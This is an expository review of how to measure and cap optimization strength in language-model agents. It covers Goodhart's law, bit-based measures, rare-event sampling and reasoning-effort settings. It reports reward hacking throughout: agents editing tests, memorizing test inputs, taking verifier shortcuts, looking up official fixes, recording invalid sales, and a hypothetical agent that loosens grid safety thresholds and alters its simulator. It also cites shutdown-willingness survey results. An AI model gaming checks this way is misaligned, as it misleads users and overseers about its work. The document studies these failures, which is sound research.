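# How to measure optimization strength in language-model agents, and what a cap on it should count

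## What a cap on optimization is meant to do

Optimization is the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop towards a goal. It optimizes when it tries something, looks at the result and tries again, and its optimization strength is how forcefully it pushes results towards a high score. Scores rarely capture everything that users want, so an agent that searches hard enough may find a result that scores well but isn't what users wanted. Some researchers therefore propose a cap, which is a fixed upper limit on some measured quantity. An agent that would exceed the limit must stop or choose differently. A proposal for a cap must also specify which quantity to limit. Candidates include the amount of text a model writes to itself and the rarity of the result it brings about.

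### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary code called a harness. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop that the harness runs. The harness starts a history that contains only the task and sends it to the model with a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. It then adds the model's response to the history. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the history and sends the updated history back to the model. Otherwise, the response is the final answer and the loop ends.

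A step is one round of the loop, usually one tool call and its result. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text the model may write for itself before it answers or acts.

Limits on this loop are already routine. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* mentions stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations, as a common way to keep control of an agent. The software developer Simon Willison includes the limit in his definition of an agent as something that uses tools to achieve goals "in a bounded loop". It is less clear whether such a bound limits anything that matters for safety.

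### Proxy scores and reward hacking

The score an agent pursues is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its users want. For coding agents, the proxy is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. Gui points out that passing the tests only approximates a correct fix.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when they are used for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known rewording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which bear directly on caps. In the regressional form, score and goal are imperfectly correlated, so the top-scoring option tends to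 be worse than its score suggests. In the extremal form, optimization moves outside the range where score and goal were correlated. Extremal failure is the more worrying of the two for anyone who tests an agent under weak optimization and then lets it search hard, because the tests may not reveal it.

Reward hacking is getting a high proxy score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Known examples in coding, according to Gui, include changing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a success signal. *SpecBench* (2026) compares an agent's scores on tests it can see with its scores on held-out tests that combine the same features the way a real user would. Every frontier agent in its experiments passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests were still lower. One agent delivered a 2,900-line "compiler"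 that was a lookup table of memorized test inputs. Smaller models showed larger gaps between the two scores, so reward hacking is not limited to the most capable systems.

Experiments also show directly that optimizing a proxy can create the gap. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models a boat race on a small grid. Arrow tiles pay a visible reward, while a hidden reward tracks what the designers wanted, which was laps of the circuit. Before training, small open models scored poorly on both rewards. After training on the visible reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. They earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones, where completing laps would have earned around 50. The optimization pressure came from training rather than from a longer search by a finished model, but the proxy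 failed as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

### Why a small error matters more as the search gets stronger

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, treat "optimizing power" as a number $k$ that can be turned up. In one version of their model, an agent that starts with probability $p(x)$ of bringing about state $x$, and that assigns the state value $g(x)$, ends up with probability

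$$\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

At $k=0$ nothing changes. As $k$ grows, probability flows to whatever the agent values most.

Their example is a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The agent has the first three values right but puts the crash at 1.0. With equal starting chances for the four settings, the formula gives these results:

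| Optimizing power $k$ | Chance of a crash | Average human value, agent with the one error | Average human value, agent with correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The same error causes no loss at zero optimization power and a nearly total loss at high power. It affects only one state in four, but in that state it is almost as large as it could be. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, misjudging a single state is always enough to make such a catastrophic proxy possible, though they do not show that training is likely to produce one.

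How far one can safely select on a flawed score depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the true goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens when someone keeps only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by $M$. If large discrepancies are fairly common (a "heavy tail"), their rule of thumb is that selection can backfire once $\alpha$ falls below $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about the top half of options. With 0.99 it is the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If goal and discrepancy both follow the bell curve instead, the corresponding formula implies that a score with correlation 0.99 can be used to select down to roughly one option in fifty billion before it stops being informative.

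Under Goodhart's law, strong search is not always harmful. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged and does no harm under any amount of selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a case in which the proxy stays informative and further optimization raises the goal to its maximum. In such a case, a cap only reduces the value achieved. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the more familiar pattern across a wide range of simulated environments, in which optimizing the proxy first improves the true objective and later damages it.

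The case for a cap rests on not knowing when further optimization of a proxy starts to do harm. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate this point in advance, because doing so would require a precise statement of the goal the proxy stands in for. They conclude that developers need a principled limit, though the limit they have in mind applies to training. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that, under their assumptions, a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy ends in catastrophe. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law: however little information about the designer's wishes goes into a proxy, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure still beat what the designer could get from an agent that knows nothing. The theorem shows that a good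 level exists but not how to find it, and a practical cap has to be stated in units that an engineer can measure.

### A running example

The following case is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic; they do not estimate the behaviour of any real model. A user tells an agent to make a failing test suite pass. The proxy score is the share of tests that pass, and what the user wants is working code. The agent's base policy, meaning its behaviour before any extra search, selection or training, produces three kinds of attempt:

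| Attempt | Share of base policy's attempts | Proxy score | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes nothing | 60% | Unchanged | Not specified |
| Honestly repairs some of the tests' underlying faults | 39.9% | Higher, but short of full marks | About 40 |
| Edits the tests so that all pass | 0.1% | Full marks | 2 |

Under its base policy, the agent cheats once in a thousand attempts, while an agent that reliably finds the highest score cheats every time. The cheating edit takes a twentieth as many tool calls as an honest repair but is about four hundred times less common, so measures of effort and measures of rarity will rank the two differently.

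Real hacks can take more work than this. The agents in Gui's experiments faced 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no answer to find. They typically began with honest work, and searched the project's version history or the wider file system for a ready-made solution only once that work stalled. A measure that works well on the invented case could still work poorly on these agents' behavior.

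### Three kinds of quantity a cap could count

A cap on inputs limits what goes into a run. It might count reasoning tokens, elapsed time or inference compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. These are the easiest to measure, partly because providers charge for them.

Other caps limit the agent's search. They might limit the number of steps it takes, the number of candidate solutions it compares before keeping one, or its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing. The harness can easily count steps, but the planning horizon depends partly on the model's reasoning and is much harder to observe. Measures of inputs and search together make up the process-based measures, which describe how the agent worked rather than what it brought about.

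A cap can instead limit what comes out. One option is to limit divergence from the base policy. The standard measure, KL divergence, takes the log of how much likelier the agent makes each behaviour than the base policy does, and averages it over what the agent does. Another option is to limit outcome extremity, which is how rare a result is, or how far from normal, compared with a baseline. Rarity converts naturally into bits. It is also the basis of the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary behaviour instead of taking the best.

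The choice among these matters because a limit guarantees only what it controls. Wahi compares a KL penalty with a cap on edits to an agent's instructions. Both discourage large changes, but a one-line instruction can transform behaviour while a long addition may barely affect it, so the edit cap doesn't reliably limit behaviour. Similarly, a cap on tokens guarantees only that the agent uses few tokens. A designer who relies on it for anything else, such as modest outcomes, needs evidence that low token use is linked to that result.

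### Five tests for a measure

**Optimization can be measured before harm is done.** Tool requests pass through the harness, which can count them and refuse the next one. Consequences are harder to measure in time. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Recorded outages fall, so the agent's measured performance looks excellent until a blackout occurs.

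**The measure should rise when danger rises.** Even KL divergence doesn't always do this. Wahi constructs a case with three possible outputs, all equally likely under the base policy. The scorer overrates one of them. A policy that moves away from the overrated output reaches a KL divergence of 0.280, and its chance of producing that output falls from 33% to 15%. A policy that moves towards it reaches only 0.013, about a twentieth as much, but its chance of producing that output rises to 40%.

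**The cap should mean the same across models and tasks.** A limit that is cautious for one system should not be too loose or too strict for another. In the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao gave two versions of Qwen3-235B the same limit of 16,000 tokens. The version trained to reason at length completed laps and averaged 48.4 hidden points, close to the maximum, while the other averaged −10.2, so the limit did not predict which version would do the intended task.

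**An agent should not be able to meet the cap while the danger remains.** If the units are badly chosen, an agent can stay under the cap and still be dangerous, even without trying to evade it. Wahi observes that a single "edit" can replace a large block of text, and that a per-round limit lets many small edits add up across rounds. A cap on an agent has the same weakness if a harmful act uses few of the units it counts, or if the count resets with each run.

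**It leaves useful work possible.** A cap of zero would pass the other four tests but make the agent useless. Marklund and colleagues concede that constraining an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce. A tight cap may also make the agent less safe. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) hypothesizes that agents facing insufficient budgets or looming deadlines start to put finishing the task above their safety rules. Gui's agents behaved consistently with this when they went looking for the answer after honest work stalled, although they had stalled because the task was difficult, not because of a budget. If the hypothesis holds, a cap set just below what honest work requires could make cheating more likely.

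## Optimization measured in bits

One well-known measure of optimization strength depends only on the result an agent achieves, whatever the agent did to get there. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from the observation that a working car is a tiny target, because almost every way of arranging its atoms gives something that doesn't drive. A strong optimizer hits targets that chance would almost never hit. To put a number on this, rank all possible outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences, find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

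$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

Here $x$ is the outcome achieved and $p(y)$ is the baseline probability of outcome $y$, meaning its probability without the optimizer. The sum covers every outcome that the optimizer ranks at least as high as $x$. Each extra bit means the sum is half as large, so a result in the best half of outcomes scores one bit and a one-in-a-million result scores about 20.

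In the running example, the base policy is the baseline and attempts are ranked by proxy score. Honest repairs and test edits together make up 40% of attempts, so an honest repair counts as $-\log_2 0.4$, or about 1.3 bits. Only the test edits, which make up 0.1% of attempts, get the maximum proxy score, so they count as about 10 bits. An attempt that fixes nothing counts as zero bits, because every attempt does at least that well.

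Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), interprets the number of bits as how much a result would surprise an observer who believed that nothing was optimizing. A high score is therefore evidence of an optimizer, but a single result can also be luck, because the base policy in the example produces a ten-bit result once in a thousand attempts without searching. Averaging the bits over many attempts measures the agent rather than one result. An agent that always edits the tests averages 10 bits. The base policy averages 0.54, so "no optimization" isn't zero on this scale, unlike in the model of Cross and colleagues, where it is $k=0$.

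### What the definition needs

The formula needs a preference ordering, a space of outcomes and a baseline, and the answer can change with any of them.

The outcomes have to be ranked in the order the agent pursues. If they are ranked by the user's preferences instead, a test edit is no better than an attempt that fixes nothing, and its score drops from 10 bits to zero. A test suite supplies an ordering for coding tasks, but an agent might be pursuing something else. Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to infer what the optimizer prefers, and then inferring how strong it is. This is worth doing only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the added assumptions.

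Bits measure how rare a score is, regardless of the method used to reach it, so a test edit and an honest repair with the same score get the same number of bits. Suppose the task were easier, and 5% of the base policy's attempts honestly repaired everything. Then 5.1% of attempts would get full marks, and a test edit would score 4.3 bits, as would an honest full repair. Cheating therefore stands out only where honest work seldom reaches the top score.

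A larger space of outcomes can raise the number of bits without making the task harder. Suppose an agent has to print the smallest whole number it can, and it prints 0. If the printer can print numbers of up to ten digits and every printable number counts equally, that answer scores about 33 bits. If the limit is twenty digits, the same answer scores about 66 bits.

The baseline usually has the largest effect. The table below scores the same two results against four invented baselines:

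| Baseline | Honest repair | Test edit |
|---|---|---|
| The three kinds of attempt are equally likely | 0.6 bits | 1.6 bits |
| The base policy of the running example | 1.3 bits | 10.0 bits |
| A base policy that repairs honestly in 30% of attempts and edits the tests in another 30% | 0.7 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Random changes to files, which disable the tests once in a billion tries and repair the code once in a quadrillion | 29.9 bits | 29.9 bits |

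The third row is the most troubling for a cap. If training has already made cheating a habit, a test edit is ordinary behaviour for that model and scores under two bits. In the last row, the gap between the two results disappears because nearly all random changes that do at least as well as an honest repair disable the tests.

*Measuring Optimization Power* describes how people tend to take their own competence as the baseline, so they give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. For language models, the wording of the request is also part of the baseline. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that innocent rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and each factor of ten is 3.3 bits.

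A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to formalize the idea, argues that choosing the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default distribution that reflects this already contains a theory of which tasks are hard. The difficulty is smaller for a language-model agent because developers can choose a particular model, prompt and set of tools as the reference. The bits then measure departure from that reference, so any flaw in the reference also affects the measurement.

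### Rare, large and difficult are different things

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, raised the best-known objection in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). Bits measure how hard it would be to find a solution that good by chance, not how good it is. An AI might find a plan that is ten thousand bits rarer than the best human plan but only a tiny bit better, and Armstrong doesn't think we should fear such an AI. A harmful plan can also have a low score. If the one attempt in a thousand that earns full marks did so by wiping a company's database rather than by editing a test file, it would still score 10 bits.

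Several commenters replied that this is how the measure should behave. If half of all solutions are already worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, one bit is enough to reach that level, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. On this view, the gain is small because of the problem, not the optimizer. The reply is reasonable if the aim is to describe a search, but it doesn't help someone who wants to limit harm, because harm depends on the outcome, not on how many alternatives ranked lower. Armstrong suggested measuring large deviations from the status quo instead, which is closer to outcome extremity.

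Rarity can also be a poor guide to difficulty. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader called Toby compares two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two of the $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. Someone who tried random outputs and learned only "pass" or "fail" would find it harder than the second.

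The test edit in the running example is like Toby's first task. The base policy rarely chooses it, but an agent that does has almost nothing left to work out.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores performance by amount rather than rank. An agent stacking blocks scores 0 if it does no better than random behaviour and 1 if it does as well as its own abilities allow. This partly avoids Armstrong's objection because the size of the result counts. But the performance needed to score 1 depends on what the agent can do. An agent that measures blocks badly and a far more capable one can both score 1, because the score measures how fully an agent uses its abilities rather than how much it can change the world.

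### Later formal variants

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, so it can give a higher score to the worse of two agents. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always gets 3 does better on average than one that gets 0 or 4 with equal probability, which averages 2. But the first agent averages 0.58 bits and the second 0.79.

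The variants are meant to account for the value of outcomes as well as their order. To compare them on the running example, let $u$ be the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, and suppose $u$ is 0 for an attempt that fixes nothing, 0.5 for an honest repair and 1 for a test edit.

The first variant, from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, weights each outcome by how far its value exceeds that of the worst outcome, $u_{\min}$:

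$$-\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)\,\big(u(y)-u_{\min}\big)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,\big(u(y)-u_{\min}\big)}$$

The fraction is the part of the baseline's expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as $x$. A test edit now scores 7.6 bits and an honest repair scores zero. A weakness of this formula is that the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. Adding an impossible disaster worth −1,000 raises the edit's score to 10.0 bits and the repair's to 1.3. Such an addition brings the score back to Yudkowsky's original figure, although the review describes it as a way to make the score arbitrarily low.

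John Wentworth's approach converts values into probabilities, $q(x) = 2^{u(x)} / \sum_y 2^{u(y)}$, and asks how well the agent's results fit them. If $p_a$ is the distribution of results that the agent produces, the score is

$$\sum_x p_a(x) \log_2 q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \log_2 \sum_y 2^{u(y)}.$$

The last term is the same for every agent, so one extra "bit" is one extra unit of expected value. An agent that always edits the tests scores half a bit higher than one that always repairs honestly. If the developer records the same test results as percentages, the difference becomes 50 bits.

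Alex Altair proposed in 2012 to measure the rate at which expected value grows relative to its current size. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel adapt this to a comparison between an agent and a baseline:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u]}{\lvert \mathbb{E}_p[u] \rvert}$$

This measure isn't in bits, and it depends on where the scale's zero is set. For example, an agent that always edits the tests scores 4.0, but adding 1 to every value lowers its score to 0.67 without changing its choices.

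Scott Garrabrant's proposal is the most interesting of the group. It gives an agent credit only for the smallest change to the baseline that would do at least as well:

$$\min_{p' :\; \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p')$$

The size of the change is a KL divergence, with the expectation taken under the baseline. Extra changes that don't improve an agent's results don't raise its score. The measure applies only to whole distributions, so single outcomes have no scores that one could average. It also behaves oddly in the running example. An agent that always repairs honestly scores only 0.59 bits, because a policy that edits the tests about 30% of the time reaches the same average with less change. An agent that always edits the tests scores infinity, because only a policy that always edits them can match its average.

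| Measure | Base policy | Always repairs honestly | Always edits the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 0.54 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Value-weighted | 0.01 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Wentworth | −1.9 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Altair (not in bits) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Garrabrant | 0 | 0.59 | Infinite |

A theorem in *Optimisation Measures* makes it unlikely that a better formula will satisfy everyone. It concerns six properties one might want in a measure. The measure should change smoothly and should not depend on the units of value or its zero point. It should be zero when expected value is unchanged, rise whenever expected value rises, and give a mixture of two policies the average of their scores. The only measures with all six properties are the change in expected value from the baseline and rescaled versions of it. Any more informative measure must lack at least one of the six.

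Yudkowsky's measure has an averaging property that Garrabrant's lacks, which creates a risk when setting a cap. If the cap is an average of 1.3 bits, an agent can repair the code honestly every time, but it can also edit the tests in 13% of attempts and achieve nothing in the rest.

### Dividing optimization by resources

Yudkowsky also suggested treating intelligence as a kind of efficiency, by first measuring a system's optimization and then dividing by the resources it used. He recalls in *Optimization* that a senior AI researcher wanted to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objected that this counts the resources a system uses as achievements.

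Dividing optimization by resources makes sense only if the two can vary separately. If tokens or computing time measured optimization strength, the ratio would be the same for every system and couldn't be used to compare them. In the running example, an honest repair yields 1.3 bits for 40 tool calls, or 0.03 bits per call. The test edit yields 10 bits for 2 calls, or 5 bits per call, about 150 times as many. A limit on tool calls would therefore stop the honest repair before the test edit.

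Dividing bits by resources has its own problems, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that the method is "very naive". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed, because bits are logarithms. Blind random search needs about $2^{40}$ tries to find a 40-bit result and $2^{80}$ to find an 80-bit one, which is a trillion times as many for twice the bits. Hanson preferred a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. Yudkowsky settled for the more modest claim that one can rank systems by what they achieve with equal resources.

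Ignoring resources altogether also causes problems. Commenters on Armstrong's post noted that exhaustive search, which tries everything, gets the highest possible score if it has unlimited time. Armstrong replied that a real system that runs out of time achieves nothing and scores accordingly. The exchange ended in rough agreement that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and time limit, not to an algorithm alone. For a language-model agent, the score therefore measures the model together with its harness and budget. Researchers still use the term "optimization power" differently. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a guide from a group that studies the theory of agents, reserves it for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

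### Estimating the bits by sampling

Yudkowsky never expected anyone to compute exact bits for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate. A coding agent in a sandbox is one of the easier cases. The test suite ranks the results, and the developer can run the base policy many times and count how often it scores at least as high as a given result. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the same quantity for ordinary text, the probability that a model's output scores at or above a threshold. Sampling cannot reveal the agent's true preferences if they differ from the test score, or consequences that appear only outside the sandbox.

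The number of runs needed depends on how rare the result is. If a result has probability $p$ and the developer makes $n$ independent runs, the estimated share has variance $p(1-p)/n$. For small $p$, the typical error as a fraction of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so ten expected occurrences give an error of roughly 30%, or about half a bit. Reaching ten takes 25 runs for the honest repair, which has a probability of 40%, and 10,000 for the test edit. Each additional bit doubles the number. Liu and colleagues give a similar figure, about a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. Sampling on that scale is practical for short texts but less so for agents, where one sample can be a run of dozens of tool calls.

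With too few runs, the estimate is often useless. After 1,000 runs of the base policy, there is a 37% chance of having seen no test edits, which would make the estimated share zero and the score infinite. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample that is too small cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. On Yudkowsky's scale, those are 33 and 66 bits. Seeing no test edits in 1,000 runs does, however, imply with 95% confidence that the score is at least 8.4 bits.

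Small samples can also make a model's ordinary behaviour look safer than it is. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model trained to refuse such requests. When the model gave its most predictable answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

Better sampling methods can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare event's probability, within limits. Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered model that produces the rare outputs more often, then reweighted the results to recover the original probabilities. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so a fixed budget can measure three to four more bits. Liu and colleagues kept the original model and spent more of the budget on partial texts that looked likely to end in the rare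 event. For one event with a probability of about one in 80,000, their best version was roughly twice as efficient as plain sampling. The version that judged partial texts by the final score alone was less efficient than plain sampling, because a partial text often gives little sign of how it will end. The same problem could arise with an agent that works honestly for an hour before it starts gaming the tests.

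The probabilities of still rarer events remain difficult to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, or about 17 to 30 bits, where plain sampling is impractical. They used small models and a single output token, and some of the existing methods they compared gave estimates of zero for the rarest cases. Their method avoids many of those zeros by searching the model's internal activations, but its accuracy depends on how well an assumed distribution of those activations matches the real one.

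## Reasoning tokens and effort settings

A single run gives a count of reasoning tokens, while measuring a rare result in bits can take thousands of runs. A token limit would be a precise cap that is easy to apply if longer reasoning meant stronger optimization. Researchers have tested this by letting the same model reason for different lengths and comparing its behaviour. Some models cheat more when they reason longer, others become more honest, and some hacks need almost no reasoning.

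### How developers limit reasoning

The simplest limit is a hard token budget, a number of tokens that the model may not exceed. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide for software developers, lists such budgets for older Claude models. Many systems also limit a model's total output, including its reasoning, so a model that reasons for too long may have no tokens left for its answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had this problem with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, under a limit of 8,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. After further training on medical advice, the model ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions.

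Forced early stopping avoids empty answers. The experimenter lets the model reason for up to a fixed number of tokens. If it hasn't finished by then, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

Newer commercial models usually have an effort setting instead, with levels such as low, medium and high. OpenAI says its setting guides how much the model thinks, and Anthropic says its own controls how many tokens Claude spends on a response. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low effort, always reasons at high effort, and has no constraint on reasoning depth at maximum effort. The level changes how much a model tends to reason but doesn't set a token limit.

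### One label, different amounts of reasoning

The available effort levels also vary by model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five, from low to max, with no way to switch reasoning off, whereas OpenAI also offers "none" for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. Docker warns that older OpenAI reasoning models still produce hidden reasoning tokens when a developer selects "none", while GPT-5.6 and later models stop reasoning. Defaults differ too. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists no reasoning as the default for GPT-5.1 and medium effort for earlier models, so a developer who upgraded while relying on the default would have switched reasoning off.

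To compare models, researchers have to turn these labels into something measurable. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) set "low" to 2,480 reasoning tokens and "high" to 16,000 for Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro, it used the built-in levels, where the model determines how many tokens to use. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) requested specific budgets from several models and found only a modest correlation between the budget and the length of the reasoning.

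Studies also disagree about whether an effort setting mainly caps computation or scales it. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that two models wrote almost the same number of tokens on arithmetic problems at every effort level, and that the type of task mattered far more than the setting. It concludes that the setting works mainly as an upper budget, and that training largely determines how much of the budget a model uses. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, instead compare effort in agents to a multiplier on computation. On software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every level, they found that moving from low to extra-high effort raised the average cost per task from $0.27 to $1.24. Both findings may be right, since an agent has many more occasions to use extra effort than a model solving an arithmetic problem.

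Higher effort can improve one model's results and worsen another's. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical mechanisms, put the same 200 questions to two models at low and high effort. At high effort, Sol's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. A rule such as "no agent may run above medium effort" therefore doesn't mean the same thing across models. A token limit is at least well defined, but the boat race showed that two versions of one model can use the same allowance very differently.

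### Where more reasoning brings more cheating

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest increase. Models read descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and had to write a logical rule that explains the difference. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also cheat by writing "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which labels every train correctly but explains nothing. A checker that only compares labels accepts both answers.

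To tell general rules from shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed the objects. Train0 became t1, its car became c1, and the colours stayed the same. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails because they no longer refer to anything. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original trains and failed on the renamed ones.

GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. At high effort, 70% of its shortcuts came from the hardest quarter of the tasks. Listing trains takes little thought, so the model could presumably have done it at low effort too. Longer reasoning may have changed what answer the model accepted after failing to find a rule. Gui's coding agents similarly looked for a ready-made solution only after honest work had stalled. However, Helff and colleagues tested only one type of puzzle and could not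 inspect GPT-5-mini's reasoning.

Agents show a comparable rise on real software. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark where the project's version history sometimes contained the official fix. The agent read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and blocked most of the internet, it still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high. With these restrictions, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Looking up a known fix defeats the purpose of a test of problem-solving, but it would be sensible in many jobs, so not every case is a hack in the ordinary sense. Each task ran only once per effort level, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

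Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weaker result in a wider survey of eight situations where a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the checker accepts any text in the right format. All six models they compared gamed the tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. For each model, more reasoning reduced gaming in at least one situation. Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

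Their results with reasoning switched off matter most for a cap. The two Claude models gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. A designer who cut their reasoning from "low" to zero to make them safer would not have reduced the gaming and might have increased it.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, report what they call alignment collapse at greater reasoning depth. They gave models competition maths problems, then gave them the same problems with irrelevant text added or with the instructions wrapped inside an unrelated scenario. If $A$ is accuracy on the original problems and $A'$ is accuracy on the altered ones, their alignment loss rate is

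$$\frac{A - A'}{A}.$$

For Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, wrapping the instructions had these effects:

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, wrapped | Alignment loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 28.8% | 9.2% |
| 2,048 | 40.0% | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| 4,096 | 49.2% | 32.9% | 33.1% |

Despite its name, the measure records lost maths accuracy, not dishonesty or cheating. The model still solved more of the wrapped problems with 4,096 tokens than with none, but a distraction took away a larger share of its ability. Wu and colleagues attribute this to longer reasoning drawing the model's attention away from the original instructions, which then have less influence. If that is right, an agent that reasons at length could come to neglect a constraint that its user stated at the start. The effect isn't universal, though. On a set of logic problems,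 irrelevant text lowered the accuracy of another model, GLM4.6, by no more than 0.3 percentage points at any depth.

Longer reasoning can also change how models answer questions about themselves. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71%. Trends on most of their other safety questions were flat or noisy. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of how a model would act, and Claude often questioned in its reasoning whether the preference it described was real.

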